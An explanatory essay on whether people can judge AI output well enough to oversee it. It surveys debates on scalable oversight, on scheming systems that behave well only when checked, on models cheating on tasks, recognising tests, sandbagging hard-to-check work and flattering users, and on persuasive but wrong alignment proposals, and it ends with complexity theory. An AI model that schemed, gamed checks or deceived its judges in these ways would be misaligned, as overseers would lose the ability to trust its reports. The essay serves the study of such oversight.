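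A witness helps only when the judge can state what they are looking for. Another case is a C program that someone has outsourced as part of an app. The customer wants to know that the code does what they intended and has no security holes. Formal verification tools can prove that code meets a specification, but Wentworth says that writing the specification takes at least as much work as writing the code, assuming the customer understands what they want well enough to state it. Someone choosing a fridge has the same problem. Even if an AI system proved mathematically that one fridge was best for the buyer's long-term values, the buyer could not tell whether the proof made the right assumptions about those values.

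Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind who shares much of Christiano's view, replied that Wentworth was attacking the claim that judging is easy, not the claim that judging is easier than producing. Hidden faults in a fridge count against the second claim only if building a better fridge from scratch would be easier than noticing the faults, and for nearly everyone it would not be.

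Shah is right about the comparison, so the examples from Wentworth's house do little to refute the optimists' slogan. The examples also rest on impressions. Wentworth thought his claim was testable but costly to test. One commenter who had researched pens agreed with him, while another said that learning about popular products had mostly revealed good features. Wentworth himself suspected that engineers often know about the defects but organisational problems keep them from fixing them. If he is right, many defects are hard for buyers to see but easy for someone with inside knowledge to point out, and Christiano's assistants would help in that situation.

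Verification can be easier than generation and still not be good enough for supervision. A customer who overlooks a security hole still has an insecure app, even if writing the app would have been much harder than checking it. Wentworth argues that the qualities people can easily check do not usually include all the qualities they need.

Shah answered that his case for delegating safety research does not depend on the research being easy to judge. Suppose developers have systems twice as smart as people and must align systems four times as smart. If the first systems are aligned, using them for alignment research improves the odds of aligning the next ones. If they are not, research by people alone is unlikely to change much. This argument takes the pace of AI progress as fixed. If developers could slow down, finding out that they cannot judge the work would be a reason to do so. Shah accepts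 that the difficulty of judging bears on whether to work on slowing progress.

### One property that nobody can check

Mark Xu, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, said Wentworth had not described Christiano's views accurately. Xu accused Wentworth of defending the modest claim that some properties are hard to judge while relying on the much stronger claim that most important ones are. Wentworth replied that he didn't need the stronger claim. He argued that if people's survival depends on a system having a property they cannot check, that one property is enough to prevent them from outsourcing the system's alignment. He suggested that such a property might be whether the system deceives people strategically, whether it builds another AI system, or whether it understands words such as "human" and "dead" as people do in unfamiliar situations.

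Xu answered that strategic deception covers many behaviours, that people can detect some of them, and that each detection is evidence about whether a system is dangerous. Another participant summarised the dispute as whether catching many kinds of deception is enough to prevent the kinds people cannot catch. This participant guessed that Xu would put the chance above 30% and Wentworth below 5%.

Xu then said he also thought the chance was fairly low for developers committed to building a powerful system whatever they found. He hoped developers would learn how often their training produces deceptive systems, and stop or change that training until they understood more. They could also study the simpler kinds of deception to learn about the harder ones. On this view, partial judgement is useful as a warning if people act on it. Much of the disagreement was by then about institutions, because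 the other participant doubted that AI companies would act on the warning and thought it more likely than not that a company would willingly deploy many deceptive systems.

### Outputs that people can check and outputs that matter

In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues for a stricter limit, that people cannot check any AI output powerful enough to make the world safe. He assumes that aligning one advanced system is not enough, because somebody else could soon build an unaligned one. The first system must therefore help people take some drastic action that removes the danger, which he calls a *pivotal act*. If people already knew how to carry out such an act, they would not need the system. The plan must rely on things they do not know, so they cannot trace all its consequences beforehand.

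The weakest step in the argument is the inference that people cannot check a plan because they could not have devised it. This holds for some work but not all, since specialists might be able to follow a proof that none of them could have found. Yudkowsky expects plans to be different because their consequences play out in the real world, which people understand only in part. He adds that people could not guarantee that a plan was safe if it came from a human as clever as themselves who was trying to fool them, so they should not expect to do so with a plan from a more capable system.

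Christiano gave the most developed reply, also in 2022. He called the claim "probably wrong and clearly overconfident", because in almost every area of research and development it is much easier to recognise good work than to produce it. A mediocre computer scientist can recognise an important new idea, and it is far easier for physicists to see that general relativity explains the known phenomena than it would have been to invent the theory. He thinks the same applies to deception. Someone could build a chip that only looks useful, but recognising a good argument that it is useless would be much easier than designing the deception. He also argues that success need not depend on one pivotal act, because AI systems could reduce the danger gradually, for instance by improving alignment research and by showing convincingly that unaligned systems are dangerous.

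Gradual work also lets people learn from experiments. Christiano expects that researchers can study, in the laboratory, systems that exploit their rewards and measure whether a remedy works. If systems fake good behaviour during training, he thinks there is a better than even chance that researchers can study that in the same way. His argument is a strong answer to the claim that no useful output is checkable, since Yudkowsky would have to show that many modest, checkable results could not add up to safety. It is weaker as evidence about AI producers, because the experts in his examples could usually test the work or examine it for years, and the people who produced it were mostly trying to get it right.

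### Training for persuasive proposals

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, apply the objection to the plan of having AI do alignment research. If the judges cannot tell good alignment proposals from bad ones, rewarding the proposals they approve trains a system to write persuasive proposals rather than to solve alignment.

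Wentworth gave a version of this argument that relies on counting. Consider all possible ten-page documents. Some would strike a human judge as good alignment proposals, and a smaller number would both look good and be good. Because being good is a complicated extra requirement, he expects the second group to be exponentially smaller. Another commenter supplied invented numbers. If $2^{200}$ proposals look promising and $2^{100}$ of them are correct, a randomly chosen promising proposal is correct with probability

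$$\frac{2^{100}}{2^{200}} = 2^{-100}$$

Giving the judge more time helps, but perhaps not enough. In the same example, five years of study by a top researcher cuts the number of promising proposals to $2^{150}$, which is still about $10^{15}$ for each correct one.

Christiano objected that the count applies equally to proposals written by people, yet people do produce good research. A producer does not pick at random from everything that would persuade a judge, so the number of bad proposals is weak evidence of how often the producer writes one. He suggested thinking instead about delegating to capable human sociopaths who do not care about the goal. He agreed that for short evaluations, fooling the judge is easier than doing good work. For long ones, with well-informed critics pointing out flaws, he thought doing good work soon becomes easier, though how soon depends on the kind of work.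 Experiments on persuasive wrong answers can test part of this.

Wentworth replied that human researchers have some access to how they reached their own conclusions, and can trust the process as well as the result. An AI system might think very differently and find it easier to fake an explanation that people can follow than to reason in a way they can follow. He and Christiano eventually agreed on where they differed. Christiano thinks the better people are at evaluating arguments about alignment, the more they gain by delegating the work. Wentworth thinks evaluating arguments is no easier than producing them until people are almost perfect at evaluating.

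Leike conceded part of the objection in the same discussion. The strong version of his claim was that people could recognise good alignment proposals, or at least never accept a bad one. Rejecting some good proposals would matter less, since the system could generate more. If the strong version were true, he wrote, reinforcement learning from human feedback should in principle be enough to align the first automated researcher. He thought it was unlikely to be true, though he was not certain that it would fail for the first useful systems. He relied on a weaker claim, that people with AI assistance are better at evaluating alignment proposals than at producing them.

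Another critic thought people would be too easily convinced even without an AI system trying to persuade them, and gave cryptography as an example. Designing AES, a widely used encryption standard, perhaps took a tenth of the effort that researchers had spent learning what makes a cipher secure, and they still can't prove that AES is secure. Christiano had no doubt that recognising a good cipher is easier than designing one. The critic was including the effort of learning to judge ciphers, whereas Christiano was comparing the two tasks for people who already know how. Alignment researchers are still learning to judge work in their own field. In a separate discussion, someone replying to Wentworth placed alignment between mathematics, where recognising a good result is far easier than finding one, and subjects where everything depends on complicated judgements.

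## The view that it depends on the kind of task

Judging may be easier than producing in mathematics but not in subjects that depend on complicated judgements, so it helps to know what makes a task easy to judge. Wei answers this from the point of view of someone training a model. His "verifier's law" is that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He predicts that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify.

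For Wei, a task is easy to verify to the extent that it has these properties:

- People agree on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- Checkers can work on many solutions at once.
- The result of the check closely tracks how good the solution is.
- The check ranks solutions from better to worse instead of only passing or failing them.

One of his examples is a puzzle for AlphaEvolve, a Google system that works by sophisticated guess-and-check. The task is to find the smallest hexagon that holds 11 hexagons of a fixed size. It is always clear which of two hexagons is smaller, and a computer can measure many attempts quickly. Neural networks learn through a long series of small adjustments, and a task like this gives each adjustment a clear signal.

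Wei doesn't think judging an answer is always easier than producing one. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes as much work as adding them, and checking every fact in an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years. People can make some tasks easier to check by preparing, for instance, an answer key or a thorough set of tests for a program, but they have to know the answer already, or at least know what to test for. Wei also says that a layperson can quickly tell whether a site like Instagram works, though building one takes a team of engineers years. But the layperson wouldn't see the hidden security holes that worried Wentworth.

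As evidence for the law, Wei notes that AI has solved most benchmarks, and that virtually all the popular ones of the past decade have every property on his list except the ranking. But researchers choose benchmark tasks partly because they are easy to grade. *Benchmarking Real Work*, a two-part series on measuring AI capabilities, argues that this selection makes models look more capable than they are. It offers the anecdotal evidence that models seem to do worse on tasks that people grade by hand. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) similarly reports that AI systems barely seem to try on conceptual and writing tasks that are very hard to check. These impressions fit Wei's law, but they also suggest that success on benchmarks is a poor guide to how AI will do on other tasks.

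In *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, Helen Toner asked how far gains on automatically graded tasks would spill over into other work. If the spillover is small, AI systems will rarely far exceed people at work that people find hard to judge, but they will also give people little help with that work. If it is large, AI systems could become very good at research that nobody can reliably check.

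### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Leike drew a related distinction in 2024. A *crisp task*, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear success criteria on which experts reliably agree. On a *fuzzy task*, such as working out what a research paper implies, reasonable experts may disagree about the result. Most tasks lie between these extremes.

A fuzzy task can still be easy to judge. People recognise a photograph of a bus at a glance, even though it is hard to write down exactly what makes it one. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Aleksandr Bowkis, Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving of the UK's AI Security Institute therefore call a fuzzy task *hard to supervise* only if human judgement of it is systematically flawed.

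This helps to explain why current models write well. Some people take their good writing as a sign that training on checkable tasks will generalise to everything else, but Bowkis and colleagues reply that writing is fuzzy but easy to supervise. People can tell good prose from bad, so developers could train models directly on human feedback about prose. If Bowkis and colleagues are right, good writing is little evidence of how well models will do on tasks where human feedback is unreliable.

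Leike agreed with the reader of *Alignment is not solved* who had pointed out that even clear-cut research tasks are full of fuzzy choices, but he thought most of these choices do not matter much. He thinks researchers have made other parts of alignment measurable besides weak-to-strong generalisation. In automated auditing, for example, one model tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third grades the result. Where no such measure exists, researchers could write a detailed rubric and keep refining it until it is hard to cheat.

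Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes AI systems working towards a score of this kind. Another commenter on Leike's post objected that such a score can be computed but does not reflect the hard problem researchers are trying to study.

### Judging the work and judging its source

People rarely judge a piece of work only by looking at it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), gives the example of a string theory textbook. Readers can try to follow the physics, which is *output-focused evaluation*, or ask about the reputation of the professors who wrote it and whether other physicists reviewed it, which is *process-focused evaluation*.

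People often combine the two without noticing. In Carlsmith's example, a detective asks Bob where he was on the night of a murder. Bob's story is detailed and consistent, and the detective believes it, partly because an ordinary person would struggle to invent it. A superintelligent Bob could invent it easily. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an honest suspect tells a story this good 90% of the time and an ordinary liar 5% of the time. An honest suspect is then 18 times as likely as an ordinary liar to tell such a story. If a superintelligent liar also manages it 90% of the time, the detective can't learn from the same story whether Bob is honest.

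Similarly, a manager reviewing code may catch innocent mistakes but miss bugs that an employee has hidden on purpose. The review can still be good enough if the manager has other reasons to think the employee isn't hiding any. Carlsmith sees this as a further reason why judging colleagues' research is a poor guide to judging an AI system's, because researchers usually have good evidence that their colleagues are trying to do good work.

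To simplify the problem, Carlsmith assumes that the AI system only has to match top human experts and, at first, that it is not *scheming*, meaning covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Such a system can still flatter its judges' biases, cheat on a test, or produce work that the judges don't know how to evaluate. Scalable oversight should help, but he isn't sure how much. He doubts that a giant team of average crowdworkers could judge new string theory research, even if they split it into small questions and listened to AI systems debate them.

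When people can't judge a system's outputs, they have to predict its behavior from cases they can judge. Suppose researchers can grade answers to physics problems of difficulty 1 and 2 but not 3. They can train a system on difficulty 1, test it on difficulty 2, and use the result to estimate how it will do on difficulty 3. The estimate could be wrong if something changes between 2 and 3 that did not change between 1 and 2. This method is also unreliable for a scheming system, which could behave well wherever it expects people to check. Carlsmith therefore also wants tools that show what a system is trying to do. If these tools worked well enough, people could know that a system was doing its best on a problem they couldn't grade, though its answer might still be wrong.

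### Why experiments make research easier to judge

Carlsmith sorts research by the methods people have for evaluating it. In what he calls "number-go-up" work, people ask whether a precise measurement improved, such as a model's error in predicting text. In "normal science", such as biology, they ask whether an experiment was well designed and whether a hypothesis fits the data. These questions are fuzzier, but scientists have a good record of answering them, because experiments keep correcting their ideas. Carlsmith groups mathematics with normal science, because people have strong formal methods for checking it. In "conceptual research", such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, neither experiments nor formal methods help much when people need a verdict, so they have to rely on thinking and arguing, and they often go on disagreeing.

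The categories do not depend on how much original thought the work takes. Einstein's theory of relativity was a major conceptual advance, but Carlsmith counts it as normal science because physicists could check its mathematics and test its predictions. Some fields have become easier to test by experiment over time. When researchers first proposed debate as a way to supervise AI, it was conceptual research because they had no good way to test it, but someone who proposed it today could run the experiment.

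A commenter on Carlsmith's essay suggested that experiments matter so much because they can settle arguments. In biology, a few people with good judgement often work out the answer early from indirect evidence, and can then collect more until everyone else has to accept it. Philosophers have no equivalent way to do this, so bad ideas survive, and the people who hold them gain senior positions and hire others like themselves.

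Much alignment research is normal science in this sense. Researchers train a model, see how it behaves, and test their explanation with another experiment. Carlsmith thinks they have advantages over biologists, because they can inspect and change everything inside a model and run experiments at the speed of a computer. Other alignment work is conceptual, such as identifying new dangers and deciding on an overall strategy. Carlsmith expects a safe superintelligence to require a lot of conceptual work, and this is the work he most worries people will fail to evaluate.

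*AI Safety Isn't So Unique*, a forum post, argues that alignment is not so different from other fields. In any field, it argues, people can judge whether a paper is technically correct and whether it will lead to further work, but they may wait years to learn whether it was useful. Nobody can train a system directly on whether its research cured Alzheimer's disease. Even AI companies trying to improve a metric have to choose the right one, and have sometimes chosen badly. AI companies therefore have a strong commercial reason to learn how to train AI systems on research that is hard to evaluate, and what they learn may help with alignment.

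Carlsmith takes some comfort from the same incentive, but he cautions that a flaw in the argument that a system is safe could be catastrophic. A company that misjudges research on AI capabilities can lose a training run and try again. He adds that companies might automate AI development first and learn to evaluate fuzzier sciences only after their systems have become dangerous.

### Using experiments to reach conceptual research

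Carlsmith proposes automating experimental alignment research first, because people can judge it better than conceptual research, and then using large amounts of it to improve the methods for judging conceptual research. He denies that this is circular, because people might not need major conceptual advances to build an AI system that does conceptual alignment research, just as they would not need to do much physics to build one that does physics. He is only cautiously optimistic, since arguing that such a system is safe is partly a conceptual task.

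Several of the experiments he proposes use questions whose answers the researchers know but the judge does not. Researchers could have one AI system argue for the true answer and another for a false one, and see which form of debate leads the judge to the truth. They could keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other specialities can use the model to reproduce them. For conceptual work, they could insert subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments and test whether AI help lets people find the mistakes they had missed. They could also train a model on data up to some date and ask it to forecast what came next.

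These experiments would show whether a method works on questions that have known answers, or at least expert agreement. Applying the method to an open question about superintelligence is the kind of step from difficulty 2 to difficulty 3 that Carlsmith describes in his physics example. He recognises that philosophy and forecasting are harder to use for these tests than string theory, but notes that philosophers agree fairly well on what counts as a forceful objection, even when they disagree on the big questions.

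Wentworth objected to an assumption he saw behind the plan, that people can train AI systems to produce conceptual insights if they can check those insights once they see them. He thought this worked for a highly capable system, which would find whatever checkable insights existed. He was much more doubtful about systems of roughly human ability with a realistic amount of training, which the plan relies on. Such a system might miss important ideas, and the judge could not tell, just as a judge cannot tell whether a critic that reports no flaws has missed some. Wentworth said this had already happened to him, when a model praised his work without mentioning a basic confusion in it.

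Carlsmith replied that developers face the same difficulty when they ask an AI system to suggest more efficient ways to build models. They can test each suggestion but can't tell what the system overlooked. He wanted reasons why alignment would be harder to automate than other research, and he didn't think general pessimism about training was one. Wentworth roughly agreed. If training fails to make AI systems good at conceptual work, he expects it to fail for normal science too.

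Even if alignment research is no harder for AI systems than other research, people could still need them to do it better than other research. Developers who overlook a better design end up with a slower model and may find the design next year, but people who overlook a way for a system to escape their control may not get another chance to prevent it.

### Mistakes that survive review

Bowkis and colleagues doubt that even experimental alignment research is easy to judge once people use it to decide whether a system is safe. They imagine a developer that uses one generation of AI agents, alongside human researchers, to study the next. The work ends in an *overall safety assessment*, which estimates the probability that the new agents are not scheming. If the estimate is high enough, the developer deploys the new agents, which then help to assess their own successors. Bowkis and colleagues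 assume that the agents doing the research are not scheming. They are concerned with a developer that is wrongly confident in its assessment, and they set aside the case where everyone knows they have failed to find a solution.

One of the two hard-to-supervise tasks that matter most to them is judging what a proxy measurement shows. Developers can't safely let a powerful model try to do serious harm, so they have to measure something else, such as the model's answers in an honesty test, and decide what this implies about its behaviour when the stakes are real.

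Leike's team had to make such a decision when it saw early signs that models could recognise tests. The team removed a set of training data that had made Claude Opus 4.5 much more aware of being tested, and the final model was less aware and less misaligned. Leike concluded that test awareness explains only a small part of the improvement in Anthropic's models. This may well be right, but it is a judgement about what the tests mean, and running the same tests again cannot confirm it.

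The other task is combining many pieces of evidence whose errors are related. Both tasks would be difficult even if people did all the research, but Bowkis and colleagues expect mistakes in AI research to be harder to spot. One reason is that training on human approval leaves the mistakes that reviewers tend to miss. Some mistakes will also be unlike human ones. An agent testing a model for scheming might name the file "scheming_test.py", revealing the test's purpose to the model, which a human researcher is unlikely to do. Reviewers may also have to hurry through much more work. Eventually, agents may design the measurements that other agents try to improve, so one hidden flaw could spread through all the research that follows.

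Current models cheat on some difficult tasks, and people can still easily catch many of these cases. The claim that people will catch fewer in future is a prediction. Its most speculative part is that a solution for superintelligence may rely on concepts or patterns that no human can follow, in which case reviewers could not find any errors.

In most sciences, mistakes that get past reviewers come to light later. Nineteenth-century physicists generally believed in the ether, a medium that was supposed to carry light, until Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to abandon it. They could correct this mistake because ideas in physics are easy to test. Mistakes are corrected less well in psychology, where ideas are harder to test. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment researchers can't count on finding their mistakes later, because a mistake may come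 to light only when a misaligned system is deployed.

Leike is less worried about the early stages. In his replies to comments, he expects a period in which AI systems do more and more of the research while people still evaluate the important results, notice repeated errors and change the systems' instructions to avoid them. This would deal with errors that people notice while the systems are too weak to do much damage, but not with errors that become important only in more capable systems. Bowkis and colleagues warn that methods that work on today's models may not work beyond human level.

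### Ten papers that share an assumption

Bowkis and colleagues illustrate the problem of related evidence with ten papers, each of which suggests that the next generation of agents is not scheming. Together they seem to make scheming very unlikely, but all ten may rely on the *persona selection model*, the theory that training picks out one of the many characters a model has learnt to imitate. If the theory is wrong, all ten papers could be misleading.

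Their example has no numbers, but some invented ones show how much this matters. Suppose researchers start out thinking that the new agents are 50% likely to be scheming, and each paper reports that the agents passed a different test. Agents that are not scheming pass each test 90% of the time. Scheming agents pass 30% of the time if the paper's main assumption is right, and 90% of the time if it is wrong, because the test then cannot tell the two apart. Each paper's assumption has a 10% chance of being wrong. Scheming agents therefore pass any one test with probability

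$$0.9 \times 0.3 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.36$$

If the ten papers rely on ten unrelated assumptions, the researchers can multiply. After ten passes, the probability that the agents are scheming is

$$\frac{0.36^{10}}{0.36^{10} + 0.9^{10}} \approx 0.0001$$

or about 1 in 9,500. If all ten rely on the same assumption, it is right for all of them or wrong for all of them. The probability that scheming agents pass every test is then $0.9 \times 0.3^{10} + 0.1 \times 0.9^{10}$, and the probability that the agents are scheming is

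$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.3^{10} + 0.1 \times 0.9^{10}}{0.9 \times 0.3^{10} + 0.1 \times 0.9^{10} + 0.9^{10}} \approx 0.09$$

or about 1 in 11. No individual paper has changed, and each one states its own uncertainty correctly. Researchers who wrongly treated the papers as independent would underestimate the risk by a factor of almost 900.

| Papers reporting a pass | Probability of scheming, separate assumptions | Probability of scheming, one shared assumption |
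|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 29% |
| 3 | 6% | 12% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 9.1% |
| 20 | 0.000001% | 9.1% |

If the papers share an assumption, the probability never falls below about 9%, however many the agents write. One more paper that relied on a different assumption would cut it to about 4%. An AI system that can produce hundreds of papers in a week therefore adds little safety unless somebody can tell which of them are separate evidence.

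That is difficult because researchers may not know what the papers have in common. They can easily see when two papers use the same technique, but they may not notice when the agents that wrote the papers, or the people who reviewed them, have the same training and therefore the same blind spots. The connections can also change suddenly. If a new model learns to influence its own training, every paper that assumed models couldn't do this becomes unreliable at once. Reviewers could ask an agent to pick out the few papers that matter most, but they would then be relying on its judgement.

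Existing methods of scalable oversight do not solve this. Most of them break a hard question into easier ones and assume that the answers are simple to put back together, like the steps of a logical argument. A safety assessment has to combine probabilities, which requires knowing how they are related. Even if human judges evaluated each of the ten papers correctly, a method that multiplied their answers would still give a risk of 1 in 9,500.

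## What complexity theory proves about checking and finding

Leike's first piece of evidence that judging takes less computation than producing comes from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time and memory it takes to solve problems. The claim is precise but unproven, and it applies only to problems of a particular form.

### P, NP and the witness

Complexity theorists study how the time needed to solve a problem grows as the input gets longer. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* gives the standard definitions for yes-or-no problems. *P* contains the problems that a computer can always answer in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. *NP* contains the problems for which every "yes" answer has a short witness that a computer can check in polynomial time, and no witness passes the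 check when the answer is "no". Polynomial growth is much slower than exponential growth. For an input of length $n = 100$, $n^3$ is a million and $2^n$ is about $10^{30}$.

In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of a Meta employee who has to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Even among 1,000 users there are more than $10^{260}$ groups of 300, and nobody knows a method that is significantly faster than trying them all. But if somebody provides a list of 300 names as a witness, the employee only has to look up 44,850 pairs to check it.

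Every problem in P is also in NP, because a computer that can answer the question by itself does not need a witness. The conjecture P ≠ NP is that some problems in NP are not in P. Finding the group of friends is one of tens of thousands of *NP-complete* problems. A fast method for any of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

A computer can check a witness for a "yes" answer to an NP-complete problem in polynomial time, but if P ≠ NP, any method that always solves the problem takes more than polynomial time on some inputs. This result covers only the worst case, so many inputs may still be easy. It also describes how running time grows with input size, so it doesn't determine how long any particular input takes. Most importantly for supervision, it compares finding a witness with checking one already supplied. A judge who has no witness and must decide whether a group of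 300 friends exists has to solve the same problem as the producer.

### How large the gap is

P versus NP was still open in December 2026, and Fortnow does not expect AI to settle it soon. But AI systems have recently changed what researchers believe about the size of the gap between finding and checking. Many researchers had assumed the *exponential time hypothesis*, a claim stronger than P ≠ NP that Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi introduced in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for each of $n$ variables satisfies a list of conditions that involve three variables each. The hypothesis states that every method for 3-SAT takes at least $2^{cn}$ time for some fixed $c > 0$.

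In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced a proof, found by an AI model, that the hypothesis is false. As Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm solves 3-SAT in time of roughly

$$2^{O\left(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}\right)}$$

The exponent grows more slowly than $n$, so the algorithm refutes the hypothesis. The practical saving may be tiny. If the formula's hidden constant were 1, the exponent for a problem with a million variables would still be about 967,000. The algorithm also gives nothing new for many other NP problems. Fortnow had not verified the proof himself but thought it safe to treat the hypothesis as refuted. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams have been helping to organise an independent review.

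A month later Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, and Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, accepted it. Fortnow calls this the algebraic analogue of P versus NP in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026). The result concerns how many additions and multiplications it takes to compute certain large polynomials, and it does not settle P versus NP.

So the formal evidence for the optimists is still a conjecture, and hundreds of studies relied on a stronger version that now appears to be false. The new algorithm is nowhere near polynomial, so it doesn't make P = NP likely. In an AFP interview published in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), Impagliazzo said he expects AI to do most of the solving in his field and leave people to verify and explain, though people may keep that role only until next year.

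### What supervision may lack

Checking the list of friends is quick because the task has a formal criterion that a program can apply to a proposed solution, a short witness exists, and the producer has found the witness and is willing to hand it over. Any of these conditions may be missing when people supervise AI systems.

Wentworth's fridge buyer lacks the criterion. Choosing the best fridge is not a problem in the sense of complexity theory, because nobody can write down what a program would have to compute. If the buyer could write a quick program that scored any fridge by their long-term values, they could easily choose by scoring every fridge in the shop and buying the one with the highest score.

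Some tasks have a formal criterion but no known short witness. Suppose the Meta employee has to report how many groups of 300 friends exist. The right number is well defined, but a producer who answers "4,182,337" has no obvious way to prove it briefly. A list of that many groups would be long, and it wouldn't show that the producer had found them all.

P ≠ NP has no bearing on cases where the producer of an answer has no witness or withholds it. Leike gives an example of the first, a system that can predict how drugs affect the body but can't explain its reasons. A producer may withhold a witness out of malice or for other reasons. For example, a company that wants to sell a new drug candidate may refuse to reveal the molecule's structure, although a buyer needs it to test the claims.

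### "No flaw exists"

A reviewer who approves a program implicitly claims that it has no serious flaw. Such claims belong to *co-NP*, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short witnesses. For example, the claim that some input of at most 1,000 characters makes a program leak a password within a minute is an NP claim, because the input is the witness. The claim that no such input exists is a co-NP claim, which one bad input would refute but no single input could confirm.

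Eurasia Review illustrates the difference with a record from the travelling salesman problem, in which the goal is to find the shortest round trip through a list of places. In March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a route of length 855,597 through 24,978 places in Sweden. Anyone with the data could confirm its length by adding up the distances. By June researchers had shown that no route could be shorter than 855,528, so the best possible improvement was 69 units. Showing that no route was shorter than Helsgaun's took them until May 2004 and the equivalent of about 85 years of work by one processor.

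Most complexity theorists believe that NP ≠ co-NP. If they are right, some true claims that no flaw exists have no short witness, so even a cooperative producer could not supply one. The conjecture implies P ≠ NP, but nobody knows whether the reverse holds. Complexity theory gives some hope for confirming flaws, but it also gives reason to expect that certifying their absence is hard in general.

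Some claims of this kind are easy to check. The claim that a number is prime means that no smaller number except 1 divides it, but checking it doesn't require trying every possible divisor. Mathematicians found short witnesses for primality in the 1970s, and in 2002 they found a polynomial-time method that needs no witness. Whether people can certify that something has no flaws may depend on whether anyone has understood it well enough to find such a shortcut.

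### Rice's theorem

Without the limits of 1,000 characters and one minute, there are questions about programs that no general method can answer. Rice's theorem, which Leike mentions among his caveats, proves that no general method can determine whether a program has a given property of its behavior, as opposed to its wording, unless all programs have the property or none do.

The proof uses the halting problem, which Wentworth used as his counterexample. One property the theorem covers is answering 7 to every input. Given any program M, one can easily write a new program that runs M, ignores the result, and then answers 7. The new program has the property exactly when M halts. A procedure that could always recognise the property would therefore decide whether any given program halts, and no procedure can do that. A similar construction works for every other such property.

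Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, applies Rice's theorem and related results to AI. He concludes that no procedure can check highly general systems in a reasonable amount of time and certify every safe one without ever certifying an unsafe one. He also concludes that no procedure can tell in general whether a safe system will stay safe after it rewrites itself. He argues that having one AI system supervise another doesn't help, because the supervisor would be just as hard to certify.

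The theorems he relies on are well established, but supervisors do not need everything that he shows to be impossible. They can reject any system or modification whose safety they cannot establish, even if that means rejecting some safe ones. Christiano took the same approach when he suggested sending back a program that might not halt. Supervisors also have to judge only the system in front of them, not every possible one. Roman Yampolskiy, who doubts that people can control advanced AI, accepts this point. He replied to Leike in the comments on *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, repeating a remark from his own paper that people do not have to deal with an arbitrary AI and can design one with the safety properties they want.

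That is an answer to Rice's theorem, but it may not help much, because developers train today's neural networks and do not design them to be easy to check. Questions about how a network of fixed size behaves on prompts of limited length are decidable, since someone could in principle try every prompt. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 words there are about $10^{94}$ prompts of 20 words, and nobody knows a shortcut. This practical difficulty does not depend on Rice's theorem.

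### Easy to make, hard to recognise

P ≠ NP concerns how hard it is for a producer to answer a question that someone else has chosen. A producer who can choose the question has an advantage. In the example from the replies to Wentworth, the question is built from the product of two large primes (a *semiprime*). A judge who sees only the product has to factor it to find the primes, but the producer started with the primes and multiplied them.

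A *hash* is a short scrambled fingerprint of some data that is practically impossible to reverse, and it can make the judge's task harder. Suppose a producer picks a prime that is 128 binary digits long and publishes its hash, a string of 256 binary digits. The prime is a witness that the string is the hash of such a prime. If a string is not the hash of any such prime, nobody knows a short witness for that, and the obvious way to check is to hash every candidate. There are more than $10^{36}$ candidates, so a machine that tried a billion billion every second would need tens of billions of years.

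Programmers have the same advantage when they write their own code, because they can stay within the techniques they understand. A reviewer has to understand whatever techniques the author used. This is one reason reading someone else's program can be harder than writing one's own, even when the two programmers are equally able.

The semiprime also shows that judging can be harder than producing even when the producer is no more capable than the judge. Both could have made such a number, but neither could recognise one that somebody else had made. Since the factors would settle the matter, the example supports setting tasks that come with witnesses and refusing outputs without them.

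### A judge as strong as the producer

There is a simple argument that judging an answer cannot be much harder than producing one, at least when somebody else sets the question and there is only one right answer. A judge who can do the task can do it independently and compare the two answers. This saves no time, as with Wei's long sums, but it is reliable.

The argument is weaker when there are many right answers, because two sound programs for the same job may share no lines. A judge who has written a sound program still doesn't know whether the producer's program is sound. The judge can discard the producer's program and use their own, as Leike suggested for code that might contain a hidden flaw, but then they gain nothing from having a producer.

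Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved a related result that needs no second attempt at the task. They showed how to turn any model that generates mostly valid outputs into a classifier that tells valid outputs from invalid ones. The classifier calculates how probable the model considers an output and accepts it if the probability is above a threshold, 1 divided by the number of possible invalid outputs. They test it on a mixture in which half the examples are valid and half are errors picked at random. Its error rate is at most

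$$\frac{1}{2}\left(e + \frac{|V|}{|E|} + \delta\right)$$

where $e$ is how often the model generates an invalid output, $|V|/|E|$ is the number of valid outputs divided by the number of invalid ones, and $\delta$ measures how far the model's probabilities are from matching its training data at that threshold. If a model errs 4% of the time, valid outputs are very rare among all possible outputs, and $\delta$ is 2%, the classifier is wrong at most 3% of the time.

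A model that rarely makes mistakes cannot assign much probability to invalid outputs, so few invalid outputs can pass the probability threshold. Kalai and colleagues use the result in the other direction, to explain why models make things up. If a model can't tell valid statements from invalid ones, it must sometimes generate invalid ones.

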